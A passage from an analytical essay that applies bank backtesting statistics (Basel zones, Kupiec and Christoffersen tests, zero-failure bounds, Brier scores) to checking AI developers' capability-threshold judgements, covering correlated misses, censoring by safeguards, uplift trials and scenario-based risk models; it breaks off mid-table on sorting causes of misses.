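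Campbell calls the statistic undefined for a year without exceptions, because it involves the logarithm of zero, and points to a related test that avoids the problem. Under the usual convention that 0 × ln 0 equals zero, the statistic is 5.0, which exceeds the critical value of 3.84, so the supervisor would reject the risk model as too cautious. But an accurate risk model has an exception-free year 8.1% of the time and seven or more exceptions 1.4% of the time, so the test wrongly rejects it about 9.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The critical value is an approximation for large samples, and 250 days is a small sample when only two or three exceptions are expected.

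The test also misses many faulty risk models. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that one year of data gives a 65% chance of detecting that a model has 97% coverage when the bank claims 99%, and that two years raise the chance to about 90%. A supervisor who waits for a second year of data gets a better test but leaves any faulty model in use for longer.

### Exceptions that come in clusters

Both the zones and Kupiec's test ignore the timing of the exceptions. Suppose two banks have four exceptions each. One has an exception in each quarter, while the other has all four on consecutive days in October because the market became more volatile and the bank's risk model was slow to adjust. Both banks are in the green zone and get a Kupiec statistic of 0.77.

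The second bank has the more worrying record. Its risk model should have raised VaR after the first bad day, and for the rest of that week the bank held too little capital for its risks. Campbell suggests that four exceptions in a row may be a stronger sign of bad risk management than eight spread evenly, although only the eight would raise the capital requirement.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised earlier work for merely testing coverage, and proposed a test for this kind of clustering. The test asks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception than on other days. It sorts the 249 pairs of consecutive days in the year into four groups:

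| | Next day no exception | Next day exception |
|---|---|---|
| First bank, after an ordinary day | 241 | 4 |
| First bank, after an exception | 4 | 0 |
| Second bank, after an ordinary day | 244 | 1 |
| Second bank, after an exception | 1 | 3 |

At the second bank, an exception followed 1 of 245 ordinary days (0.4%) and 3 of 4 exceptions (75%). Christoffersen's statistic is twice the difference between two log-likelihoods, one using these separate rates and the other using a single rate for all days (4 in 249, or 1.6%). For the second bank, the log-likelihoods are −8.75 and −20.49, so the statistic is 23.5. The first bank's statistic is 0.13. The critical value is again 3.84, so the supervisor would reject only the second bank's risk model. Adding Kupiec's statistic to Christoffersen's gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with a critical value of 5.99.

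In simulations, the joint test detected flawed risk models modestly more often than Kupiec's test. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, generated 1,000 artificial series of returns whose volatility changed from day to day, and applied several flawed models to them. One based its VaR on the past 500 days of returns, a common method known as historical simulation. Kupiec's test detected the flaw in 23.2% of the series and the joint test in 33.1%. Another model had the right average volatility but treated it as constant. Kupiec's test detected that flaw in 21.4% of the series and the joint test in 25.4%.

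Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring days, so it has no power against exceptions that tend to recur a week apart. Campbell describes a later test that uses the time between exceptions. In one setting it detected 46% of the inaccurate risk models, compared with 28% for Christoffersen's. Every such test checks for a particular pattern, so whoever chooses the test needs some idea of how risk models usually go wrong.

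Independence also matters because the binomial formula assumes it. If exceptions tend to cluster, the zone boundaries are in the wrong place. This is a moderate problem for 250 trading days, but it may be a severe one for threshold judgements. It is easier to see how severe after working out the zones as if the judgements were independent.

### Twenty threshold judgements

Under the 1996 framework, the boundaries for other sample sizes should come from the same binomial calculation. Suppose an independent registrar has 20 completed entries from one developer, each stating a 95% probability that the threshold judgement is right. At the rate worked out earlier for Anthropic, 20 judgements would take between 15 months and two and a half years to make, and longer to resolve.

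If the developer's 95% is accurate, each judgement has a 5% chance of being a miss. The chance of no misses in 20 judgements is 0.95^20, or 35.8%. The chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or 37.7%. The chance of exactly two is 190 × 0.05² × 0.95^18, or 18.9%, because there are 190 ways to pick two judgements out of 20. Repeating the calculation for higher numbers of misses gives the probabilities used to set the zones.

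| Misses | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or fewer | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.85% | 35.85% | Green |
| 1 | 37.74% | 73.58% | Green |
| 2 | 18.87% | 92.45% | Green |
| 3 | 5.96% | 98.41% | Yellow |
| 4 | 1.33% | 99.74% | Yellow |
| 5 | 0.22% | 99.97% | Yellow |
| 6 | 0.03% | 99.997% | Red |

The yellow zone starts at three misses, the lowest count at which the cumulative probability reaches 95%, and the red zone starts at six, the lowest at which it reaches 99.99%. An accurate developer would land outside the green zone 7.5% of the time, a slightly lower false-alarm rate than in the banks' test. The harder problem is detecting developers that are less reliable than they claim.

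| True share of judgements wrong | Green (0 to 2) | Yellow (3 to 5) | Red (6 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as claimed) | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 67.7% | 31.2% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 59.8% | 19.6% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 38.1% | 58.4% |

A developer that is wrong 20% of the time, four times as often as it claims, has about a 21% chance of landing in the green zone (1.2% for no misses, 5.8% for one and 13.7% for two). A bank with 96% coverage also has four times as many exceptions as it promised, but its chance of a green year is only 2.7%. A developer that is wrong twice as often as it claims would land in the green zone two times out of three, so the count is close to useless for detecting errors of that size.

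Kupiec's test does not solve this problem. With 20 judgements, three misses give a statistic of 2.8 and four give 5.6, so the registrar would reject the claim only at four or more misses. A developer that is wrong 20% of the time would have three or fewer, and so pass, in 41% of cases.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of companies. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, have similar frameworks. If each had 20 completed judgements and were exactly as reliable as it claimed, the chance that at least one would leave the green zone would be 1 − 0.925^12, or about 61%. If only one company were in the yellow zone, it would probably be there because of bad luck.

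The count needs more data, or has to get more out of the data it has. There are several ways to try.

### Pooling developers

If five developers each have 20 completed judgements, the registrar can pool the judgements into one sample of 100. The yellow zone then starts at nine misses. If all five developers are wrong 20% of the time, the pooled count has less than a 0.1% chance of falling in the green zone.

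However, this tests whether the industry as a whole is 95% reliable, not whether each developer is. Suppose four of the five developers are wrong 5% of the time and the fifth is wrong 20% of the time. We would expect four misses from the first four developers combined and four from the fifth. The fifth developer would do better in the pool than alone, because the expected total of eight is still in the green zone, and the chance of eight or fewer misses is 59%.

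Bank supervisors have the same difficulty with loans. In *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, a European Banking Authority staff paper, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) compared 45 banks' estimated default rates for smaller companies with the actual rates that followed. Between 2017 and 2024 the estimates were on average 1.5 times the actual rates, so the banks looked cautious as a group. Yet in a typical year about one bank in ten had a default rate at least twice its estimate. Because the estimates are long-run averages, this can happen to a sound bank in a bad year. Casellina and colleagues object to letting cautious banks make up for incautious ones, because one bank's capital can't cover another's losses. Similarly, one company's AI safeguards don't protect anyone from another company's model.

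Pooling is more useful for testing a method that several developers share. If five companies use the same virology test to conclude that their AI models are below a threshold, their combined record is good evidence about the test, even if it obscures differences between the companies. The registrar should still publish each developer's own count.

### Many small forecasts instead of a few verdicts

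Banks can get more information from the same year of trading by forecasting losses at more than one level. A risk model that produces a 99% VaR can usually also produce a 95% and a 90% VaR, and over 250 days losses should exceed these about 12 and 25 times. Campbell simulated a year of trading with a naive risk model that assumed constant volatility. Kupiec's test at the 99% level detected the model's error in 25.5% of the simulations. A test that also counted losses beyond the 95% and 90% levels detected it in 33.3%. Campbell warns that the second test can penalise a risk model that is poor at forecasting ordinary losses but good at forecasting the extreme losses the supervisor cares about.

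Banks also divide the trading book into desks. The Basel Committee requires a backtest for each desk at both the 99% and the 97.5% level. A desk can no longer use the bank's risk model to set its capital if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. Both limits are nearly five times what an accurate risk model would produce on average. Such high limits reduce false alarms, which matters because a bank may have many desks. With 100 accurate desks, the bank-wide limit of five would flag about 11 by chance every year, whereas a limit of 12 would hardly ever flag any.

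Before running an evaluation, an AI developer's staff could similarly forecast the results of its separate tasks, such as the share of attempts in which the model will exploit a given kind of software flaw, or how many of 50 laboratory protocols it will correct. Each forecast would be a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the result, and many could be checked within weeks. With 200 forecasts, the yellow zone starts at 15 misses. A team whose ranges miss 10% of the time, rather than the intended 5%, then has a 9% chance of staying in the green zone, compared with 68% if it makes only 20 forecasts.

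Those 200 forecasts would be about tasks, but the threshold is about harm. A team could forecast test scores very well and still draw the wrong conclusion about harm from them, so a good record supports only part of the threshold judgement. That record is still useful, because a team that can't predict how its own AI model will do on a test is unlikely to predict what strangers will do with the model.

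Large samples also make a pass-or-fail test too sensitive. Casellina and colleagues describe one group of 9,493 borrowers for which the bank had estimated a default rate of 1.54% and the actual rate was 1.75%. The group failed the test, and about €29 billion of loans counted as miscalibrated. An estimate less than 0.04 percentage points higher would have passed. Casellina and colleagues therefore also calculated how much the errors mattered for capital. A registrar with thousands of small forecasts would likewise need to report the size of the errors and whether they were statistically significant.

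### Scoring the probabilities

A count of misses treats a developer that was 99% sure and wrong in the same way as one that was 60% sure and wrong. An alternative comes from Lopez, in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, who proposed that supervisors ask banks for the probability of a specified event, such as a loss of more than 1% of the portfolio, and score the answers with a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier had introduced in 1950. For each forecast the score is

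2 × (p − r)²

where p is the stated probability and r is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average over all forecasts runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

For threshold judgements, the event could be that the deciding outcome places the AI model above the threshold. This also covers false alarms, because a developer that always states a high probability to be on the safe side is penalised whenever the AI model turns out to be below the threshold.

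The rule is strictly proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI model is above the threshold. If it states 20%, its score will be 1.28 if the model is above and 0.08 if not, for an expected score of 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32. If it states 5% to look safe, the scores become 1.805 and 0.005, and the expected score worsens to 0.365.

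That holds on average, but with only 20 forecasts, luck can reverse it. If the developer states the same probability every time, the false 5% scores better than the honest 20% whenever two or fewer of the 20 AI models turn out to be above the threshold. The chance of that is 21%, the same as the chance that a developer wrong 20% of the time lands in the green zone. The two chances match because, when the stated probabilities are identical, the score depends only on the count.

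Scoring adds information when the probabilities differ. Suppose two developers each have 20 AI models, four of which turn out to be above the threshold. The first developer stated 20% for all of its models and scores 0.32. The second stated 5% for 15 models, one of which was above, and 60% for the other five, three of which were above. It gets a better score of 0.21. If both developers had declared all their models below the threshold, the zones would treat the two records alike. But the second developer was much better at identifying which models were likely to be above it, and could have put extra safeguards on the five it rated at 60%.

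Lopez acknowledges that the score has no natural pass mark. Nobody can tell whether 0.21 is good without knowing how hard the forecasts were, and a developer that submits only small AI models far below every threshold could score close to zero. The score is suited to comparing forecasters who judged the same cases. An outside evaluator could submit its own probabilities for the same AI models, and the registrar could see over time whether the developer or the evaluator forecast better.

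When the outcome is a number, the registrar can also score the size of each miss. In the earlier register entry, the developer forecast that novices with the AI model would outperform those without it by less than 10 percentage points. Results of 11 and 40 points would both be misses, but 40 would be far more alarming. In simulations by Lopez, a score that added the size of each excess loss to the count ranked the historical-simulation risk model as worse than the true one in 51.5% of cases. A score based on the count alone did so in 38.0%.

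### Judgements that share the same flaws

All the calculations so far assume that misses are independent. Threshold judgements probably are not, because a developer tends to use the same evaluations, staff and elicitation methods for successive AI models. If the elicitation is too weak, it affects the judgements for all of them, and a better method published next year could show that six judgements counted as correct were all misses.

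Casellina and colleagues show how much correlation between defaults can matter. If 200 borrowers each have a 5% chance of default and are independent, there should be 15 or fewer defaults in 95% of years. If their creditworthiness is slightly correlated (5%) because they share an economy, that limit rises to 20. If good and bad years also tend to persist strongly, it rises to 27. Assuming independence, 16.7% of the banks' loans to smaller companies appeared to be miscalibrated. With realistic allowances for both effects, the figure fell to about 3%. Casellina and colleagues chose a formula that deliberately stretches the upper tail, and they do not claim that it is more realistic than the alternatives. The fall may therefore be exaggerated, but most of the apparent failures still depended on the assumption of independence.

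The same correction can be tried on the 20 judgements. Suppose the correlation between any two misses is 0.1. This means that if one judgement proves wrong, the chance that any other given one is wrong rises from 5% to 14.5%. A standard formula for correlated counts, the beta-binomial distribution, then gives these results:

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate developer has 3 or more misses | 7.5% | 13.9% |
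| Accurate developer has 6 or more misses | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| Yellow zone should start at | 3 misses | 4 misses |
| Red zone should start at | 6 misses | 14 misses |
| Developer wrong 20% of the time lands in green | 21% | 51% |

The last row uses the corrected boundary of four misses. Once the registrar allows for this modest correlation, a developer that is wrong four times as often as it claims has about an even chance of passing. The red zone practically disappears, because a developer would reach it only by being wrong in 14 cases out of 20.

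Correlation also limits the benefit of pooling. For estimating an error rate, n judgements with a correlation of c between them are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1) × c) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 20 judgements are worth about seven independent ones, 100 are worth about nine, and no number is worth more than ten. Pooling across five developers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and developers that share tests, contractors and published methods may make the same ones. The 200 task forecasts have the same weakness if they all come from one evaluation.

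Nobody knows how correlated threshold judgements are, and 20 judgements would be far too few to estimate it. Casellina and colleagues had eight years of data from dozens of banks and still considered the series too short to formally estimate how strongly defaults persist from year to year. A registrar would have to choose a correlation in advance and also publish the results for several other values.

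The registrar could also record the cause of each miss and count the separate causes as well as the misses. If six misses all come from one weak elicitation method, the developer should improve the method and repeat every judgement that relied on it. Six different causes would suggest that the developer's judgement is poor in general. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* similarly allows a supervisor to respond to ten exceptions caused by a single sudden change in the markets by requiring the bank to update its risk model quickly, rather than treating them as ten separate failures. But the committee allows this only in the most extraordinary circumstances, presumably because the bank has an incentive to attribute all its exceptions to one cause. A developer would have the same incentive, so someone else should decide how many causes there were.

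## Validating when harmful outcomes are rare or prevented

Counting a forecast's misses requires outcomes to compare it with. This is easy for market risk because a bank has a new outcome every trading day, whether or not anything goes badly wrong. Catastrophic misuse of an AI model may not occur for years, and developers add safeguards to prevent it. Bank loans to borrowers who almost never default are a closer comparison, as are rare but enormous bank losses from causes such as fraud or a failed computer system.

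### Loans that almost never default

Suppose a bank has lent to 300 governments, banks and large companies, and none of them defaulted last year. The observed default rate is zero, but the bank can't sensibly assume the loans are risk-free. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposes using the highest default rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no defaults. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) describes this method as widely used.

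If every borrower has the same probability p of defaulting, and defaults are independent, the chance that none of n borrowers defaults is (1 − p)^n. With 300 borrowers and a default rate of 0.5%, that chance is 22%, so a clean year would be no surprise. With a rate of 2% it is only 0.2%, so the true rate is very unlikely to be that high. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean year falls to 5%:

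(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 borrowers the bound is 0.99%. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean trials needed to support a claim:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To claim a rate below 1%, n has to be at least 298.07, which means 299 trials without a failure.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
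| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |

A single failure raises the requirement for the 1% claim from 299 trials to 473.

Banks sort borrowers into grades, and Pluto and Tasche use the order of the grades to tighten the bounds on default rates for the safer ones. In their example, 100 borrowers have grade A (the safest), 400 have grade B and 300 have grade C, and none default during the year. The grade A borrowers alone give an upper bound of 2.95% on their default rate. But if the grades are in the right order, grade A is no riskier than the other two, so all 800 borrowers count towards its bound, which falls to 0.37%. The bound for grade C stays at 0.99%, because its borrowers could be much riskier than those in grades A and B.

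The AI model being assessed is usually in the same position as grade C. A clean record for a powerful model would be evidence about weaker ones, but developers often have to assess the most capable model yet, and the records of earlier models don't limit what it can do.

Correlation weakens the bound because borrowers share an economy, so a year without defaults may only reflect good economic conditions. Pluto and Tasche repeated the calculation with a 12% correlation between borrowers' assets, the lowest that the Basel rules used for corporate loans. The bound for grade C rose from 0.99% to 2.78%, and the bound from all 800 borrowers rose from 0.37% to 1.31%. Five years without defaults brought the grade C bound down to 0.37%, assuming that economic conditions mostly don't carry over from one year to the next, but few AI models stay in use unchanged for that long.

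Pluto and Tasche doubted that their method would add much to backtesting, because experts' estimates would normally be well below the bound. If a bank's experts put the default rate for grade C at 0.1%, a year without defaults is consistent with both that estimate and a true rate of 0.8%. The bound can limit what a bank may claim, but it can't separate good forecasters from bad ones.

### What a clean record is worth for AI

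A developer with 20 threshold judgements and no misses could claim, with 95% confidence, only that it is wrong less than 13.9% of the time. To claim with the same confidence that it is right at least 95% of the time, it would need 59 judgements without a miss, which would take Anthropic about four to seven years at the rate worked out earlier. If misses have the correlation of 0.1 assumed before, then under the beta-binomial formula the bound after 20 judgements without a miss rises to about 25%, and the number needed for the 95% claim rises to more than 6,000.

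Nobody knows how many attacks have been attempted. Most people who use an AI model never try to build a weapon, so their harmless use doesn't count as failed attempts. If five groups tried last year and all failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 45%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that there is little data on harm from AI, but make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound. That bound is high. If attacks occur at random, after three years without one we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the average rate is below one a year.

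Clean trials are easier to produce in a laboratory. A developer could run an AI model 299 times on a hazardous task and, if it never succeeded, claim a success rate below 1%. But the claim would apply only to that task with those tools and instructions. Barnett and Thiergart accept that test results can predict performance on other tasks from the same set, but point out that real tasks don't come from a standard set. Poor elicitation could also lower the model's chance of success in all 299 runs.

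### The one-in-a-thousand-year loss

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts the Basel Committee and publishes its rules. The BIS's *Definitions and application* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from external events. Examples include embezzlement, hacking, accounting errors and earthquakes. Under the Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank could use its own method to calculate the capital it needed for operational risk, if its supervisor approved.

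The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* let each bank choose its own method, but the result had to meet a standard comparable to 99.9% confidence over one year, meaning a loss the bank should expect to exceed once in a thousand years. The bank had to combine its own loss records, data from outside the bank, scenarios based on expert opinion, and factors describing its business and internal controls. It needed five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach. Where losses were few but could be huge, the bank could rely mostly on the scenarios, but it had to check them over time against actual losses.

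At the 99.9% level, that check has almost no power. A bank with a correct figure has a 0.5% chance of exceeding it at least once in five years. If the figure is so low that the bank exceeds it once a century on average, the chance is still only 4.9%. By the zero-failure bound, a bank would need 2,995 years without exceeding its figure to show with 95% confidence that it met the standard. Banks could check their estimates of smaller losses, since they recorded everything above a limit such as €10,000, but a bank that predicts small frauds well may still predict billion-euro ones badly.

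In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the approach. *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) says this was because the approach was inherently complex and banks' methods varied too widely for anyone to compare the results. These problems had made banks' risk-weighted assets (their assets adjusted for risk, against which regulators measure capital) more variable and had eroded confidence in capital ratios.

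The committee's short statement doesn't mention backtesting, but the lack of outcomes probably contributed to the lack of comparability. Two similar banks could report very different figures, and without daily outcomes to check them against, neither the banks nor their supervisors could show which method was wrong.

The replacement is a formula that, according to BIS, starts from a business indicator, a figure from the bank's financial statements that serves as a proxy for operational risk. Multiplying this by fixed coefficients gives a basic amount, which is then multiplied by a loss factor based on the bank's average past losses. If the basic amount is €500 million and the loss factor is 1.2, the bank needs €600 million of capital. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an industry association, notes that the final 2017 rules let countries decide how to use loss data. If a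 country leaves it out, a bank with a long history of fraud needs no more capital than a bank without one that has the same business indicator.

The committee thus gave up some sensitivity to risk for simplicity and comparability. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, tested the proposed formula on hypothetical and realistic cases and found it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risk. *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) also criticises the proposal as unstable and insensitive to risk. Banks may well keep their own methods for other purposes. In the trade press article *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA*, risk managers said they still saw plenty of reason to invest in them.

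The nearest AI counterpart to the business indicator is the computing power used in training. Koessler and colleagues call it an easily measured but very imperfect proxy for risk, and recommend it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny. The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A rule based only on computing power would avoid arguments about evaluations, but it would treat dangerous and harmless models the same if they were trained with the same amount of it.

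### Harm that safeguards hide

A bank can record a default when it happens, but an AI developer whose safeguards work has no harm to record. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that something cuts off the record before the event they want to observe.

| Can the AI model cause catastrophe? | Developer's judgement | How the judgement looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Below the threshold (wrong) | Right |
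| Yes | Above the threshold (right) | Like a false alarm |
| No | Below the threshold (right) | Right |
| No | Above the threshold (wrong) | Like a false alarm |

Suppose an AI model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model without safeguards has a 30% chance of leading to a visible attack within a year. A year without an attack then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 41%. If safeguards cut the chance of an attack to 3%, a year without an attack lowers that probability only to 49.2%, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

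The censoring is also uneven. Developers put their strongest safeguards on the models they judge most dangerous, so harm is more likely to occur when a model was wrongly judged safe than when it was correctly judged dangerous. A company that evaluated its warnings by the harm that followed would conclude it had been too cautious.

Banks avoid this problem in market risk because they calculate hypothetical profit and loss on the positions held at the end of the previous day. If a trader sees a high VaR and sells shares first thing in the morning, the calculation still includes those shares.

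### Evidence that survives the safeguards

A threshold judgement is about what an AI model can do, so it can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe, for example by recording near misses. If police arrest someone who has made a working toxin with an AI model's help but has not yet used it, the case refutes a judgement that the model could not give such help, even though nobody has been harmed.

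Near misses are much less useful for estimating how often harm will occur, because that depends on what share of them turn into catastrophes. If 40 near misses have all ended harmlessly, the upper bound on that share is 7.2%, so the expected number of catastrophes in another hundred could be anywhere from zero to seven. An absence of reported near misses is weak evidence, as weak as an absence of reported misuse.

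Blocked attempts should be more plentiful. A developer can use its logs to estimate roughly how many people are trying to misuse an AI model, but not whether the answers would have helped them. To find out, the developer could take a random sample of blocked requests, run them in a secure facility on a copy of the model without safeguards, and ask specialists to grade the answers. If none of 299 answers gave real help, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the blocked requests would have received real help. The zero-failure bound works well here because the sample is random. However, the logs contain only the attempts that the safeguards caught, which probably came from less skilled attackers. Rerunning a single request also leaves out the follow-up questions a determined person would have asked.

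Controlled trials with the safeguards removed, including uplift trials, deal with the censoring most directly. If volunteers complete the task with the unprotected AI model but not without it, the developer's warning was right even though nobody came to harm. A negative result is weaker evidence. If none of 100 volunteers succeeds with the model, the upper bound on the success rate is 3%, which is more reassuring if ten people are likely to attempt the task in the real world than if thousands are.

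Barnett and Thiergart add that testers of an unprotected version can do things that attackers cannot, which gives them a better chance of finding a dangerous ability first. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals the AI model's weights. Murray and colleagues point out that the results also date quickly, because they apply to one AI model and developers soon release another.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

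Another way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is to estimate the likelihood of each step that would lead to it. Murray and colleagues, at the organisation SaferAI, published a method for doing this in December 2025 and have tried it mainly on cyberattacks. Its basic formula is:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

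Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, and an attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 25%. The chance that all three succeed is 5%, so the groups succeed ten times a year, and at $2 million each the annual loss is $20 million. Now suppose an AI model lets each group make six attempts and raises the three rates to 60%, 50% and 40%. The chance of success becomes 12%, there are 36 successes a year, and the loss is $72 million. (These figures are invented.)

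The method has six steps of its own, and some are easier to check than others.

| Step | What the researchers do | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine types of attacker, target and method, and drop the implausible combinations | Whether later attacks fit the chosen scenarios |
| 2. Break each scenario down | List the attackers, attempts, steps and damage | Investigators' accounts of real attacks |
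| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Use historical rates, case studies and expert review | Past incidents and losses |
| 4. Choose indicators | Match each part of the scenario to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks | The scores are observable, but their relevance is harder to check |
| 5. Estimate the effect of AI | Ask experts how an AI model that can do a given benchmark task would change each part | Uplift trials, with forecasts registered beforehand |
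| 6. Combine the estimates | Simulate many combinations of plausible values | The arithmetic; the total only through later trends in harm |

The estimate of risk without AI is the best supported, at least for common cybercrime. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer, and spotting planted errors is easier than knowing the right answer.

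The fifth step matters most for a threshold judgement and rests almost entirely on expert opinion. The researchers might ask experts how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware with an AI model that can reliably do a given coding task but nothing harder. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had an AI model play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when it used two benchmarks of similar skills, and they closely followed the trend in one of two groups of human experts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods could both be wrong despite such agreement.

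They hope to register forecasts of the results of cyber uplift studies in advance, which they expect to be the least noisy check available. Based on one of their scenarios, they also forecast that once AI models can solve nearly all of BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, moderately skilled attackers will carry out many more real double-extortion attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

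This forecast could go into the register described earlier if it had a number and a deadline, but the result would be hard to interpret. If attacks increased, something other than the AI models might have caused it, as Murray and colleagues note. They also argue that if the method predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, this would be significant evidence against the scenario model. That is true only if the forecast allowed for safeguards, because otherwise safeguards could have prevented the rise.

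Errors in the probabilities also multiply. In a scenario with ten steps, if every estimate is 20% too low, the product is about a ninth of the true figure. A weak evaluation can cause a larger error because it affects every estimate that depends on it. Suppose an evaluation finds no useful ability in the AI model from the example, so the estimated loss stays at $20 million, but there is a 20% chance that the evaluation missed the ability that would raise it to $72 million. The expected loss is then $30.4 million, about 50% higher. Murray and colleagues say that the risk of poor elicitation would outweigh every other parameter if they included it. Capability thresholds mostly concern rare extreme losses, and Murray and colleagues concede that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by such losses, which they would model separately.

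The Advanced Measurement Approach similarly relied on experts to fill the gaps left by having few severe losses, and regulators abandoned it because they couldn't compare the results. Koessler and colleagues also warn that setting limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A regulator could still ask developers for scenario models, which help to identify the steps where a defence would be most useful, and could require registered forecasts for any step that a trial can test. But it should not base the required safeguards on a developer's own estimate of the total risk.

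## Deciding what follows from a miss

A bank with too many exceptions has to hold more capital. The supervisor raises the multiplier in the capital requirement as the number of exceptions grows, so the penalty depends on both how much risk the bank takes and how often its forecasts have failed.

### Why five exceptions cost 0.40

Under the 1996 rules, the multiplier is 3 in the green zone, rises in steps through the yellow zone and reaches 4 at ten exceptions. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision wanted each increase to be large enough to bring a faulty risk model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days mean that losses stayed within VaR on only 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, 98% coverage requires a limit of 2.05 standard deviations and 99% requires 2.33, so VaR should have been about 14% larger. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 has nearly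 the same effect.

The committee worked this out only for five exceptions, but the same calculation gives almost the whole schedule.

| Exceptions | Coverage achieved | Multiplier that would restore 99% | 1996 multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 98.4% or more | Up to 3.25 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 3.40 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 97.6% | 3.53 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 97.2% | 3.65 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
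| 8 | 96.8% | 3.77 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 96.4% | 3.88 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 96.0% | 3.99 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current multipliers are half as large because banks now apply them to a different measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond a chosen percentile. Exceptions still raise the multiplier by nearly the same percentages as before, 13% for five exceptions and 33% for ten.

The committee said that concern about fat tails (extreme losses more frequent than a normal distribution predicts) also influenced the increments. That influence is hard to see, since none of the increments is noticeably above the figure a normal distribution implies. Under Student's t with four degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed distribution, five exceptions would call for an increase of 0.75 instead of 0.40.

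The schedule works well for the bank with the faulty risk model. That bank held $22.1 million of capital when it should have held $27.4 million, and it should expect seven or eight exceptions a year. Seven would raise its requirement to $26.9 million and eight to $27.6 million. However, the correction comes late and does not make up for the months in which the bank held too little. The higher multiplier can also outlast the fault, which makes it partly a fine as well as a correction. If the bank repairs its risk model after seven exceptions, the higher multiplier applies to a VaR that is now correct, and the bank must hold $33.3 million until enough of the old exceptions drop out of the twelve-month count.

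The schedule stops at ten exceptions. A bank with 40 would need a multiplier of about 7 to get back to 99% coverage, but the schedule still gives it 4. The supervisor can withdraw permission to use a risk model that bad, and the bank then has to calculate its capital with the regulators' standard formula.

### The burden of proof

In the yellow zone, the 1996 committee presumed that the multiplier would rise unless the bank could show that an increase was unwarranted. The bank could do this with separate backtests for different parts of its trading book, or by explaining each exception. It has the records and staff to do so. If the supervisor had to prove a fault instead, the bank would benefit from keeping poor records.

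This presumption penalises some banks for bad luck. In the earlier example of 100 banks, about half of those that left the green zone had accurate risk models. Holding 13% more capital for a few quarters is a tolerable result of such a mistake, but losing permission to use an accurate model would not be. A graduated penalty lets a supervisor act on weak evidence because the smallest penalty does little damage when it is undeserved.

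The Basel Committee wanted the capital increase to be automatic in the red zone unless there had been a major shift in the markets. It has since tightened its wording for the middle zone too. Supervisors "will impose" a higher capital requirement there, using the number of exceptions as a guide to its size.

The burden of proof would matter even more for AI than for banks. With only 20 threshold judgements, the evidence will seldom be conclusive, so whoever has to prove the case will usually lose. There is a good reason to put the burden on the developer, who has the test logs, the instructions given to the AI model and the frozen copy.

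### Sorting the causes

To decide whether a yellow-zone penalty is fair, the 1996 committee sorted exceptions by cause. The AI examples in the table are suggestions.

| Cause | Example at a bank | Response in 1996 | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty integrity | An overseas office reports its positions incorrectly, or a program divides by the wrong number | Raise the multiplier and review the risk model; if the fault is severe, consider forbidding its use | A software error marks correct answers as wrong, or staff test the wrong version |
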